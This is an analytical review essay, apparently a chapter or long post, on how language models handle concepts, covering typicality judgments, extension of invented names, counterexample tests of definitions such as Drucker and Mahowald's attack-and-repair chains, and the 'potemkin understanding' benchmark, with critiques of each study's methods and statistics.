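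The models' typicality correlations are low compared with the .3 to .6 between two people's ratings, but the two were measured differently. People gave their opinions, while the models' scores came from a geometric measurement that may not match the ratings a model would give if prompted. For example, *Toward a Unified Mathematics of Concepts* (2026) reports that four embedding-based methods placed "crowbar" among birds. Its embedding was an average of the pieces of the word, one of which was "crow", and nine of its ten nearest neighbors were birds. All four methods made the mistake because they used the same embeddings, so their agreement was not independent evidence.

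Shani and colleagues found that their results did not depend on how models split words into pieces, and were similar across prompts and ways of combining the pieces. So the splitting of words like "crowbar" probably doesn't explain the low correlations, but the gap between embeddings and answers remains.

The models ranged from 300 million to 72 billion parameters and included versions of Llama, Gemma, Qwen, Phi and Mistral. The comparison excluded closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude because outside researchers can't get the embeddings it requires. Nobody appears to have repeated the analysis on the open models released since.

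Studies of models' answers also find differences, though they use other tasks. *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (2025) tested typicality judgments and other category tasks in Italian and found that models and people agreed little, with large differences between domains. *The One-Word Census* (2026) asked 105 models to name a member of various categories. The first example given is only a rough indication of typicality, but models and people had the same most common answer in just 5 of 14 categories. For "a fruit", 14% of people said orange first, while only 3 of 828 model answers were orange.

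The models also agreed with one another far more than people did. When each model got one vote, for its most frequent answer, the top answer received 75% of the votes on average. Among people, the top answer received 34%. The comparison isn't exact, because the procedure for models differed from the one used to collect the human data, and counting only each model's most frequent answer hides variation in its answers. Still, a tester shouldn't use a panel of models to estimate how divided people are, since the models may agree on items that split people evenly.

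### Extending a new word too far

With familiar words, a tester can't easily tell whether a model has generalized from examples or is repeating common usage. Tür, Kamath and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Would you still call this Dax?* by giving objects invented names. They generated pictures of 90 objects, a third of them familiar, a third hybrids such as a boar-toaster, and a third unlike anything that exists. They then altered each object in up to twenty increasingly drastic steps, for example by removing parts or deforming its shape.

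Models and people saw the original object with its new name, then an altered version, and rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that both could have that name. Thirty people rated 80 pairs each, for 2,400 judgments. The researchers tested five models that handle both images and text: Qwen-2 VL 7B, Idefics-3 8B, Molmo-2 8B, GPT-4o Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

People and models mostly agreed about which alterations mattered. Removing or adding parts lowered the ratings most, and across kinds of alteration, human and model ratings correlated at between .69 for the worst model and .93 for the best. But the models kept applying the name to objects that people rejected. By the tenth step of removing parts or deforming the shape, people's average rating had fallen below 3, while most models still gave ratings between 4 and 6. As with the model in the table that accepted too little, the correlation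 was high despite a large difference in threshold, but these models accepted too much.

By the last step, people also rated altered versions of wholly new objects two points lower on average than altered versions of familiar ones, while the models rated both about the same. Tür and colleagues connect this to the belief in hidden natures that Keil's raccoon experiment illustrated. On that view, people will accept a badly damaged chair as the same kind of thing more readily than a damaged object they have never seen before. A difference in threshold alone would not explain this result, just as it would not explain the two groups' verdicts on chess and hiking.

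To test whether the models simply agreed with everything, Tür and colleagues gave Qwen-2 VL 1,000 pairs of entirely different objects. Its most common rating was 3 ("somewhat disagree"), but it gave a 6 ("agree") in 30% of cases, mostly when the second picture showed one of the wholly new objects. So at least part of this model's leniency probably has little to do with how it generalizes a particular word. The researchers say that any person would have answered 1 or 2, but they did not test people on these pairs, and they ran the check on only one of the five models.

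All five models are small or have since been replaced by stronger ones, and nobody appears to have published the same comparison for the leading models of late 2026. A new study could also change the wording of the question. Tür and colleagues asked whether both images "could" be called by the invented name, and taken literally, any two things could be called by the same name. People may have understood more readily than the models that they were being asked whether they would use the name for both.

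## Testing by counterexample: finding cases that a definition gets wrong

In a classification test, the tester picks the items, so they have to guess where two people's concepts might differ. In a counterexample test, the respondent searches for those differences instead.

### What a counterexample has to do

A classical definition gives conditions that are meant to pick out exactly the things a word applies to. Let $W(x)$ mean that competent speakers apply the word to $x$, and $D(x)$ that $x$ meets the definition. The definition is right if $W(x)$ and $D(x)$ have the same truth value for every $x$, so a single case where they differ refutes it.

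| | Speakers apply the word | Speakers withhold the word |
|---|---|---|
| **Definition includes the case** | No conflict | Definition is too broad |
| **Definition excludes the case** | Definition is too narrow | No conflict |

The best-known counterexamples in philosophy concern knowledge. On one traditional definition, a person knows something if it is true, they believe it, and they have a justification for believing it. Gettier argued in 1963 that someone can meet all three conditions and still not know. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, explain the objection with a case they credit to Roderick Chisholm. John looks at an animal in a field, takes it for a sheep, and concludes that there is a sheep in the field. The animal is a dog, but there is a real sheep elsewhere in the field, where John can't see it. His belief is true, and his justification is that he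 saw the animal himself, so by this definition he knows there is a sheep in the field. Philosophers generally say that he doesn't know this, because he was right only by luck, so the definition is too broad.

The case is a counterexample only if John meets all three conditions. Someone could reply that a justification has to rest on true premises, and that John's rests on the false premise that the animal was a sheep. On that reading, the definition already excludes John's case.

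The same definition may also be too narrow. Suppose Ruth is sure that Berlin is the capital of Germany but has forgotten where she learned it. If having a justification means being able to give reasons, the definition excludes her, though most people would say that she knows. Crispin Sartwell's definition drops justification and requires only a true belief that coheres with the person's other beliefs. This definition includes Ruth but still counts John as knowing, so a change that corrects one kind of error can easily leave the other.

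A good repair to a definition explains why the case went wrong, whereas a poor one just adds an exception such as "unless the animal is a dog". Linda Zagzebski proposed that knowledge is belief that reaches the truth because of an intellectual virtue, such as carefulness. She gives the comparison of a judge who follows an impeccable procedure but convicts the wrong man because someone fabricated the evidence. If someone then secretly swaps the convicted man for the real killer, the judge sentences the right person, but not because of the careful procedure. For the same reason, John's belief doesn't count as knowledge under her definition, which needs no special exception for his case. However, her definition is harder to apply, since a tester has to decide why a belief turned out to be true.

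Speakers may also disagree about a case. Fierro and colleagues surveyed 100 philosophers and computer scientists and found that the two groups preferred different definitions of knowledge. People who prefer different definitions could still agree about John, but we can't assume that they will.

### Two verdicts and a search

To find a counterexample to a definition, a respondent has to apply the definition as written, then set it aside and judge the same case by ordinary usage. Respondents can get either step wrong. The model that proposed the rural neighbors who live two miles apart misapplied the definition, since the raters thought the definition already covered them.

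Drucker and Mahowald report another case that depended on how people use the word *game*. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, offered children's make-believe with no fixed rules as a counterexample to a definition of the word. Four of the five human raters rejected the case because they did not consider such play a game, while the fifth thought it plausible to call it one. Opus accepted the case when used as a judge, on the grounds that psychologists, game theorists and ordinary speakers all call make-believe a game. That claim is not absurd, and five people with philosophical training are a small sample of ordinary speakers.

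Sometimes a definition has two readings. One definition of *accuse* was "to say someone did something wrong", and the counterexample was a mother telling her child, "You left the milk out again." On one reading, she meets the definition if leaving the milk out is in fact wrong, because she said the child did it. On the other, she would also have to say that it was wrong, which she didn't. Three raters accepted the counterexample, one thought the definition handled it, and one pointed out the ambiguity.

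A tester who records only "valid" or "invalid" can't distinguish these failures. The tester would learn more by asking the respondent both whether the definition covers the case and whether speakers would use the word for it, then comparing each verdict with people's answers.

The respondent also has to know where to look for counterexamples. They are among the things a definition includes if it is too broad, and among the things it excludes if it is too narrow. Someone who tests "a machine with an engine that carries people" by thinking of cars, buses and motorcycles won't discover that it leaves out bicycles.

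In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason showed that people often test a guess only on cases that fit it. He told participants that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a rule, and let them propose other triples to find it. Many guessed "even numbers increasing by two" and tried triples such as 8, 10, 12, which followed the rule. But the rule was any increasing sequence, so they could have discovered their mistake only by trying a triple that broke their guess.

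*FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) turned this into a game about everyday categories. A model saw three items from a narrow category, such as three vertebrates, and had to discover a broader one, such as animals. It could propose further sets of three and learn whether each set fitted the broader category. Twelve models each played 100 games of at most twenty turns. The best model, GPT-5.2-Chat, found the category in 75% of its games. The best of the models that do not reason at length before answering found it in 41%.

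Models that mostly proposed items they expected to fit did worse. Such items made up 27% of GPT-5.2-Chat's proposals and between 66% and 82% of those from the models without extended reasoning. Across the twelve models, the rank correlation between this share and success was −.78. Because more capable models could both search better and win more for other reasons, an analysis of individual games accounted for differences between models. The share still predicted success.

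Each model also supplied the feedback in its own games, in a separate conversation, so wrong feedback could have caused some of the losses. Bertolazzi and colleagues found no clear effect of feedback errors. However, an annotator checked only one proposal and one final guess per game, which means that many games with errors elsewhere would have counted as error-free. The test could easily have missed a moderate effect.

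When models are asked only for examples of a category, they have to search for cases but don't have to test a definition. As the last section described, the models in *The One-Word Census* converged on the same examples far more than people did. Their choices were not strange, since 92% of the models' most frequent answers also came from at least one person. Counterexamples usually come from the less obvious members of a category, but asking for those did not reduce the convergence much. When 44 models were asked to name an unusual fruit, 44% of the answers were durian and 34% were rambutan. If models' counterexamples to definitions converge in the same way, a panel of models may keep proposing similar borderline cases and miss flaws that other cases would reveal.

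Models can also run out of real examples and invent ones that fit the pattern. In *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge*, older language models listed kinds of 187 everyday things in Italian. About 18% of the expressions from even the best model, Llama 3.1 70B, did not occur in a large collection of Italian text. These expressions included "red California fir", apparently modelled on the names of real firs. A philosopher's counterexample may be imaginary, but it must be clear what speakers would say about it, and it is not clear whether a red California fir belongs in any category.

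### Attack and repair in repeated rounds

Drucker and Mahowald had models test and revise definitions of twenty concepts, ten nouns and ten verbs. Drucker, a philosopher, wrote a simple starting definition for each, such as "a person you like who also likes you" for *friend*. One copy of a model proposed a counterexample, another revised the definition to handle it, and the cycle repeated. The researchers told the second copy not to change the subject, make the definition trivial or merely list exceptions.

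Opus took both roles in six separate ten-round chains per concept, for a total of 1,200 cycles. In another 6,000 cycles, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash took turns at random in chains of fifty rounds. Opus then judged all of its own counterexamples and 1,800 of those from the mixed chains.

To check Opus's judgments, the two researchers and three philosophy graduate students rated 60 of its counterexamples from early rounds, without knowing which round each came from. Everyone accepted some of them. The starting definition of *game* was an activity done for fun, and Opus offered a stressed professional who plays poker without enjoying it. Poker is still a game, so the definition is too narrow. But on average the human raters accepted only 32% of the counterexamples, while Opus accepted 60%. In 96 of the 108 cases where a rater and Opus disagreed, Opus accepted the counterexample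 and the rater did not.

The researchers measured agreement by Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance. If two raters agree on a share $p_o$ of cases, and would agree on a share $p_e$ if each gave out the same number of acceptances at random, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The majority of the human raters agreed with Opus on 68% of the items, with a kappa of .42. Since Opus accepted 36 of the 60, only one set of whole numbers fits both figures:

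| | Opus accepted | Opus rejected |
|---|---|---|
| **Human majority accepted** | 17 | 0 |
| **Human majority rejected** | 19 | 24 |

Opus accepted every counterexample that the majority accepted, so its rejections look trustworthy. But it also accepted 19 of the 43 that the majority rejected, so its acceptances are little more reliable than a coin toss.

Between pairs of human raters, kappa ranged from .10 to .38. Opus's .42 isn't directly comparable with these figures because it measures agreement with a majority vote, which cancels out individual quirks, much as an average typicality rating does. Compared with one rater at a time, Opus had an average kappa of .33, while pairs of human raters averaged .27. Simple agreement was lower between Opus and a rater (64%) than between two raters (68%), but two people who both reject most cases will often agree by chance, and kappa corrects for that.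 Opus therefore seems to rank counterexamples much as the raters did but to accept weaker ones, somewhat like the models in the previous section that extended an invented name too far.

### What happened to the definitions

Opus judged 69% of its counterexamples valid in the first round, 42% to 50% in the next two, and 17% to 30% from the sixth round on. In the mixed chains, the rate fell from 48% at the start to 9% at the end. The definitions in those chains grew from an average of 11 words to 95. Opus's ratings of their accuracy rose a little over the first two rounds and then stopped rising. Letting the models see all the earlier rounds made almost no difference.

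Drucker and Mahowald conclude that models gain little from repeated attack and repair. Because the judge was so lenient, they treat its validity rates as upper limits. In the sample, a human majority accepted 17 out of every 36 counterexamples that Opus accepted. At that rate, it would accept about 33% of the first counterexamples and between 8% and 14% of the late ones. No human rated the later rounds, so the proportion could be different there.

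Opus was also judging counterexamples it had written itself. It rejected most of them, though it had produced each one as a case that the definition gets wrong, so it did not simply approve its own answers. Self-judging also can't explain the decline, which occurred in the mixed chains too, where other models wrote the counterexamples. But it could explain part of the difference between the two kinds of chain, since Opus judged 36% of its own counterexamples valid and 21% of the other models'. The human raters saw only Opus's counterexamples. They could have tested for favoritism by also rating a sample from the mixed chains.

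The decline in valid counterexamples could mean that the definitions improved or that the attackers did worse. The prompt demanded a counterexample in every round, so even a perfect player would score zero against a perfect definition, which has none. If the early repairs fixed the obvious faults, validity should fall even when the attackers are as good as ever. However, the accuracy ratings stayed flat while validity in the mixed chains kept falling. The definitions may still have improved in ways that one model's ratings on a five-point scale didn't capture. Or perhaps the attackers lost track of 95-word definitions and proposed cases that some clause already covered. An experimenter could test this second explanation by planting the same known mistake in a short definition and a long one, and counting how often models find it in each. Having people sort new items by the early and late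 definitions would show more directly whether the late ones are better.

The design may explain much of the growth in length, because the repairing model had to revise the definition after every counterexample, even a bad one. Opus rejected about four-fifths of the counterexamples it judged from the mixed chains, so most repairs there addressed faults that didn't exist. A person playing the same game could reject a bad counterexample and leave the definition alone, and a fairer test would let models do the same.

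Some of the concepts may have no short, accurate definition. Wittgenstein argued this about games, although the philosopher Bernard Suits later defended a definition of them. On prototype theory, a list of strict conditions will nearly always misclassify some cases near the boundary, and anyone who had to keep patching it would end up with a long list. The chains for *expert* roughly fit this pattern. The requirement that an expert understand the principles of a field came and went about four times per chain, as if including it and leaving it out both led to objections. The definitions in the chains for *forgive*, by contrast, almost always mentioned giving up resentment.

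The share of counterexamples that were valid also varied by concept. In the Opus chains, it was 55% for definitions of *neighbor* and 12% for definitions of *mistake*, and separate chains for the same concept gave similar results. A low share could mean that the definitions were good or that the attackers couldn't think of valid counterexamples.

The largest gap is that nobody ran the same chains with people. Drucker and Mahowald acknowledge this, and contrast the models' results with the progress philosophers have made on some concepts over long periods. But those philosophers could also reject one another's counterexamples, and they still haven't agreed on a replacement for justified true belief. Ten quick rounds between two philosophers might well stall too. The experiment is good evidence that Opus 4.5 often proposed counterexamples that trained people reject, but much weaker evidence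 that models are worse than people at improving definitions. Anthropic has also released several newer models since.

### When a program can check the counterexample

In programming and mathematics, testers can avoid disputes about whether a counterexample is valid. For a faulty solution to a programming contest problem, a counterexample is an input that the problem allows and that the faulty program gets wrong but a correct program gets right. The faulty program corresponds to the definition and the correct program to speakers' usage, so testers can check a proposed counterexample by running both programs on it.

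*Can Language Models Falsify?* (Sinha, Goel and colleagues, 2025) introduced REFUTE, a benchmark built on this principle. The best models of the time found counterexamples to fewer than 10% of the faulty programs, though they could solve about 48% of the problems themselves. Finding the flaw in someone else's solution is evidently a different skill from solving the problem, much as finding the flaw in a definition of "vehicle" differs from classifying vehicles well.

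Nobody appears to have rerun REFUTE with newer models, but similar tests from 2026 give much higher scores. *CodeHacker* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) collected programs that had passed one set of tests and failed a stricter one, so each had a known fault. DeepSeek V3.2 broke 65% of them, GPT-5-Mini 51% and Gemini 3.0 Flash 36%. With extended reasoning switched off, DeepSeek's score fell to 24%. These scores can't measure how much models have improved since REFUTE, because the models could run the faulty program and revise failed attempts, and making a program crash or run too slowly also counted as a success. The study left out the strongest models available by late 2026.

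Mathematical counterexamples are closer in form to Gettier's. A theorem has the form "anything that meets these hypotheses has this property", and a counterexample meets every hypothesis but lacks the property. John is a counterexample of this kind to the definition of knowledge, because he has a true, justified belief but doesn't know. Mathematicians can make false theorems by deleting a hypothesis that a true theorem needs.

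In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026) made 4,707 false theorems of undergraduate algebra and analysis in this way, each with a small program to check proposed counterexamples. On a test set of 201, six commercial DeepSeek and Gemini models succeeded on 42% to 58% at the first attempt. One of the researchers reviewed 177 of the checking programs' decisions and agreed with 97.7% of them. For comparison, the human majority agreed with 68% of Opus's decisions about ordinary words.

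The checking program tests each hypothesis and the conclusion separately, so mathematicians get two verdicts that people testing definitions of ordinary words usually lack. After one form of training, 61% of the answers from a small model called Qwen3-4B gave an object for which the conclusion failed, but only 50% gave one that also met all the hypotheses. The other 11% resemble using a lucky guess as a counterexample to the traditional definition of knowledge as justified true belief. The guesser doesn't know, but the guess isn't justified, so the definition doesn't count it as knowledge either.

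In a stricter test, *Learning to Disprove* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) required models to propose a counterexample and then prove it correct in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. A model trained for this task solved 222 of 1,058 problems at the first attempt. The next best, a model built for writing proofs, solved 127, and the best general-purpose model, DeepSeek-R1 from 2025, solved 61. Some of the problems contain mistakes, so the models solved a larger share of the solvable problems than these numbers suggest. The test is also a poor measure of the ability to find counterexamples alone, because a model may find a correct one and then fail to write the proof.

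Programs like these settle whether a counterexample is valid, but they need an exact standard, such as a correct program. Nobody can write an equivalent for *game*, because the standard is what speakers would say, and speakers disagree about make-believe. High scores in mathematics therefore don't show that a model would find good counterexamples to definitions of everyday words.

In mathematics, a test can include statements that have no counterexample, a control that the chains lacked. Zouak and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B 347 true theorems. When the prompt asked for a counterexample but allowed the answer that none exists, the model recognized 27% of the theorems as true. When asked outright whether each theorem was true, it recognized 36%. After they trained it only on successful counterexamples, the figures fell to 0% and 21%, and the model invented counterexamples to true theorems. They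 then trained it further, rewarding it whenever the conclusion failed for the object it proposed, whether or not that object met the hypotheses. The figures rose to 65% and 84%.

This is a very small model, and larger ones may be less affected by the pressure. But Opus and the other models in the attack-and-repair chains faced similar pressure because every prompt implied that the definition had a fault. Testers could measure the effect by including some correct definitions, such as "a whole number that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 2" for *odd number*, and allowing "no counterexample" as an answer.

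## When one model must define, classify and produce the same concept

A model that defines words well in one study and classifies badly in another may have faced harder words in the second. Researchers can rule this out by giving the same model several tasks about the same concept. Marina Mancoridis and colleagues did this in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, and found that models often misapplied concepts they could define. They called this "potemkin understanding", after Potemkin villages, which are facades with nothing behind them.

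The first example is a rhyme scheme. GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB poem the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. It then had to complete a poem whose first line ended in "out", and it ended the third line with "soft". When asked whether the two words rhyme, it said no.

### Why a few questions are enough for people

Mancoridis and colleagues argue that examiners can rely on a few questions because people misunderstand concepts in only a few ways. Someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one good question will reveal the mistake.

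To make this precise, let $\mathcal{X}$ be all the strings of text that are relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and possible examples. An *interpretation* is a function $f$ that labels each string 1 (valid) or 0 (invalid). One interpretation, $f^*$, is correct, and $\mathcal{F}_h$ is the set of interpretations that people might hold. A *keystone set* $S$ is a minimal set of strings such that

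$$\text{if } f \in \mathcal{F}_h \text{ and } f(x)=f^*(x) \text{ for all } x \in S, \text{ then } f=f^*$$

A person who answers every keystone question correctly must interpret the whole concept correctly, and none of the questions is unnecessary. A model has potemkin understanding if it answers every keystone question correctly but its interpretation differs from the correct one, $f^*$, somewhere else.

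Suppose people hold only three views of what a haiku is: a 5-7-5 poem, which is correct, a 5-8-5 poem, or any three-line poem. If asked whether a 5-8-5 poem is a haiku, only people with the correct view will say no, so this one question is a keystone. But a model might count any three-line poem of up to 17 syllables as a haiku. It would pass the test by rejecting the 5-8-5 poem, which has 18 syllables, but would wrongly accept a poem with lines of 4, 6 and 4 syllables.

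Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that keystones are valid tests for models if the interpretations a model might hold are the same as those a person might hold. A weaker condition would be enough: every interpretation a model might hold is one that a person might also hold.

This framework assumes that each concept has one correct interpretation and that each respondent always answers the same question the same way. Neither assumption holds for words like "vehicle". McCloskey and Glucksberg's students changed 12% of their answers after a month, and a student who does that has no single interpretation in this sense. Mancoridis and colleagues largely met the first assumption by choosing technical concepts with standard definitions.

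### Thirty-two concepts and four tasks

"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" covers twelve literary techniques, such as the haiku and slant rhyme, nine concepts from game theory, such as Pareto optimality, and eleven psychological biases, such as the sunk cost fallacy. The seven models tested were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.3, Qwen2-VL, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, and each had four tasks.

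- **Definition:** The model defined the concept. The researchers graded all 224 definitions themselves.
- **Classification:** The model judged whether an example was a true instance. For literature and game theory, each concept had five true examples and five false ones. For the biases, psychologists had labeled 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting.
- **Generation:** The model produced an example that met extra constraints. A literary example might have to involve friendship, use dialogue and include the word "gravity".
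- **Editing:** The model changed an example so that it did or didn't fit the concept, for instance by filling a gap in a haiku.

The potemkin rate covers only the 94.2% of cases in which a model defined the concept correctly, and it was .55 for classification and .40 each for generation and editing. (The summary row in the published conference version gives .44 for classification, but its figures for the seven models average .55.)

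The classification rate is on a different scale from the other two. Someone who guesses at yes-or-no questions gets half of them wrong, so the researchers doubled the classification error rate to make guessing score 1. A rate of .55 therefore means that models got 27.5% of the classifications wrong. They did not double the other two rates, so .40 means 40% wrong. This is why classification has the lowest raw error rate of the three even though its potemkin rate is the highest.

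The LessWrong forum post *Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper* objects that the doubling inflates the numbers and makes them harder to interpret. It then halves all three rates, which makes the errors in generation and editing look half as common as they were.

Doubling the error rate makes sense if a model knows some answers and flips a coin for the rest, because the result is then the share of questions on which it guessed. But a model that applies a mistaken rule isn't guessing. If its rule misclassified 27.5% of the examples, the doubled figure of .55 would not correspond to any share of them. Potemkin understanding is supposed to involve wrong interpretations, so the raw error rate is probably the better measure.

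The results also differ greatly between subjects. This table averages the raw error rates of the seven models:

| Subject | Wrong when classifying | Wrong when generating | Wrong when editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 27% | 40% | 34% |
| Game theory | 21% | 71% | 42% |
| Psychological biases | 35% | 16% | 29% |

In game theory, models recognized examples fairly well but usually failed to produce them. With psychological biases, they did the opposite. The tasks probably matter a lot, because if a poor grasp of the concepts caused most of the errors, we would expect the same subject to be hardest on every task.

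The game theory constraints were demanding. For Pareto optimality, a model had to fill in a three-by-three table of payoffs with a specified number of Pareto-optimal outcomes, sometimes without repeating a number. A model could know what Pareto optimality is and still get one of the eighteen payoffs wrong. One constraint for symmetric games required every payoff to be different across both players. No symmetric game can satisfy this constraint if it is taken literally, because the two players get equal payoffs whenever they choose the same action. That problem could affect only one of the nine concepts, however, and Gemini and Qwen failed on every game theory concept they had defined correctly.

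Game theory also dominates the overall editing rate, because it supplied 630 of the 791 edits.

### Models' verdicts on their own examples

Mancoridis and colleagues then asked whether models had consistent but mistaken concepts or conflicting ones. They had each model, now including the reasoning models o1-mini and o3-mini, write five true and five false examples of every concept. In a separate query, they asked the model whether each example was a true instance of the concept. GPT-4o contradicted itself on 32% of its own examples and o3-mini on 1.5%. Doubled as before, these rates give "incoherence" scores of .64 and .03, the highest and lowest among the models, which averaged .22.

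*Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models* (2023), by Xiang Lisa Li and colleagues, had already documented this kind of self-contradiction. ChatGPT correctly answered 15 when asked for 7 + 8, but answered "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15. GPT-4's judgments of its own answers were consistent with those answers only 76% of the time. Training an open model, Alpaca-30B, on its own consistent answers raised its consistency from 60% to 93%.

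Self-contradiction does not seem to explain the potemkin rates, though. The table below gives raw percentages for the seven models that did all the tasks.

| Model | Wrong when classifying | Wrong when generating | Contradicts itself on its own examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.5% | 38% | 32% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24.5% | 23% | 30.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 28.5% | 43% | 9.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.5% | 38% | 6.5% |
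| Qwen2-VL | 33% | 62% | 6.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27% | 41% | 4.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.5% | 39% | 2% |

Claude contradicted itself nearly five times as often as Qwen but made fewer mistakes on both tasks. DeepSeek-R1 almost never contradicted itself, yet it disagreed with the researchers' labels on nearly a quarter of the classification items. The consistency check used examples the models produced themselves, which may have been easy, so it could miss confusion about harder cases.

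A model can also score high without having conflicting concepts. Half of the examples were meant to be false, so a model that answered yes to everything would contradict itself half the time and score 1. Claude scored 1.04 on game theory, close to what it would get by always giving the same answer. Separate error rates for the true and false examples would show whether it did.

### Whether the automated score is a lower bound

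In a second procedure, Mancoridis and colleagues had the models write the questions as well. Whenever a model correctly answered a question from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, it had to write five related questions, answer them and grade each answer. To catch models that approve everything, the researchers also had the model add a subtle error to its answer and grade the altered version. Every unexpected grade counted as a potemkin. The average score was .62, which means that 31% of grades were unexpected.

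The researchers call this a lower bound on the true rate because the procedure misses any wrong answer that the model approves. When a model rejects its own answer, either the answer or the rejection was wrong, and they count either error as misunderstanding. In one of their examples, the rejection was wrong. Claude wrote a question asking how two people were related if one's father's grandfather was the brother of the other's mother's grandfather. It correctly answered that they were third cousins, then graded that answer as incorrect.

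But a model can make mistakes like this even if it understands the concept. Claude may know what a third cousin is but have miscounted the generations. The grading prompt also required answers to be "completely correct", including the reasoning, so an error unrelated to the concept is enough for a rejection. And if the "subtle error" is harmless, a model that correctly approves the altered answer is still marked wrong.

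Suppose a model understands every concept, but rejects 10% of its good answers over unrelated slips and writes harmless "errors" 10% of the time. It gives an unexpected grade in 10% of cases and scores .20, even though its true rate of misunderstanding is 0. The procedure can therefore overestimate misunderstanding as well as underestimate it, so the score is not a lower bound.

The scores themselves are another reason for doubt. Gemini's supposed lower bound is .86, but its rates on the 32 concepts were .54 at most. Different questions could explain that gap. It is harder to explain why the models that contradicted themselves least on their own examples tended to score worst here, with a correlation of −.52 between the two scores across the nine models. The LessWrong post also reports that reasoning models did much better on the first check but not on the second, and invites explanations.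 Perhaps these models examine answers more thoroughly and reject more of them for small faults, but nobody seems to have tested this.

Later models sometimes reject correct statements. Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, took 4,618 definitions from an international standard and made a false version of each by deleting a phrase or replacing key words with related ones. They then asked five models whether each definition was correct, testing one model both with and without extended reasoning.

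| Model | Accepted correct definitions | Rejected false definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.6% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37.8% | 94.4% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 33.2% | 96.1% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 32.9% | 89.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.2% | 92.1% |
| GPT-5.2 without reasoning | 16.3% | 96.2% |

The scores in the last column are high mostly because the models tend to reject definitions. A model that rejected every definition would score 100% in that column and 0% in the other. Averaging the two columns gives between 56% and 69%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

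The study tests whether models can judge definitions, not whether they can apply concepts they have defined, so it doesn't measure potemkin understanding. The test also has problems. The prompt printed in the paper has a slot for the definition but none for the term. If models saw only a description of a variable that sets up a neural network and its training, without the word "hyperparameter", it is unclear what a correct answer would be. Some of the false definitions also seem acceptable. The standard's definition of *conversational* describes a system in which "the interaction between the user and the system resembles a human dialog", and the false version only leaves out "between the user and the system".

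Opus often noticed such omissions but accepted the definition anyway. Many engineers might do the same, though Ejaz and colleagues did not test any. Still, a model that rejects most correct definitions could well reject many of its own correct answers, and the automated procedure would count each rejection as a potemkin.

### The missing human baseline and doubtful labels

Mancoridis and colleagues describe GPT-4o's answers about the ABAB poem as irreconcilable with any answer a human would give, but they didn't give the four tasks to people. As the LessWrong post points out, students memorize definitions for exams without being able to use them, and some of Vinner and Dreyfus's respondents defined a function correctly and then misclassified examples.

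This affects the argument as well as the size of the gap. If people can define a concept correctly and still misunderstand it, then a definition is not a keystone. A model that does the same does not meet the paper's definition of potemkin understanding, and its mistakes may be the kind people make.

In reply, the researchers accept that a definition may not be enough. They ran a simulation that also required correct answers to some classification questions, and counted a model as understanding a concept if it then answered ten more questions correctly. According to the conference version, the share counted as understanding rose from .19 when no classification questions were required first to .40 when four were, which the researchers call a modest gain. But requiring ten correct answers out of ten is a strict standard, and many people who understand a concept might fail it too. A model that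 gets 91% of questions right, each independently of the others, will answer all ten correctly only about 40% of the time.

Their other reply is that the mistakes are too basic for people who understand the concepts. In one of their examples, GPT-4o states the triangle inequality correctly, then fails to name a possible third side for a triangle with sides of 7 and 2. The reply is convincing here, since any length between 5 and 9 would do. However, the researchers picked their examples to illustrate inhuman mistakes, so the examples don't show how many of the other mistakes people would also make.

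The labels for the psychological biases are a separate problem. Three psychologists hired through a freelancing site judged whether the writer of each Reddit post showed a given bias, and the majority vote set the label. For one post, by a 19-year-old worried about his secretive girlfriend, they had to decide whether he showed "naive cynicism", the assumption that others are more selfish than oneself. That is hard to know about a stranger from one paragraph.

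The paper doesn't report how often the psychologists agreed. If each was right 80% of the time, independently of the others, the majority would be right about 90% of the time. A perfect model would then disagree with about 10% of the labels and have a potemkin rate of about .2. The design also didn't ensure that half of the posts showed the bias, so guessing might not score 1. But these problems explain only part of the result, because the models still got about a quarter of the classifications wrong without the psychology items.

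### A similar test on newer models

All seven models are well out of date, and nobody appears to have published a test of 2026 models on the same 32 concepts. The closest substitute uses visual puzzles instead of words. Each puzzle in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) turns 400 of these puzzles into a test modeled on the potemkin benchmark. Models had to define the rule by writing a program, judge whether other pairs followed it, produce a new pair, repair a faulty one, and work backward from the second grid to a possible first one.

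The researchers tested Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, MiniMax M2.5 and Kimi K2.5. After writing a program that worked on a puzzle's examples, the models misjudged 3% to 17% of other pairs, depending on the model, and 7% to 22% of the pairs they produced were wrong. These error rates are much lower than those on the 32 concepts, but the tasks differ too much for the comparison to show how much models have improved. The puzzles are also public, and at least some of the models had probably trained on them. On fifty new puzzles, the models misjudged 5% to 30% of pairs, and 25% to 50% of the pairs they produced were wrong, though the error rates for produced pairs come from only 10 to 60 attempts per model.

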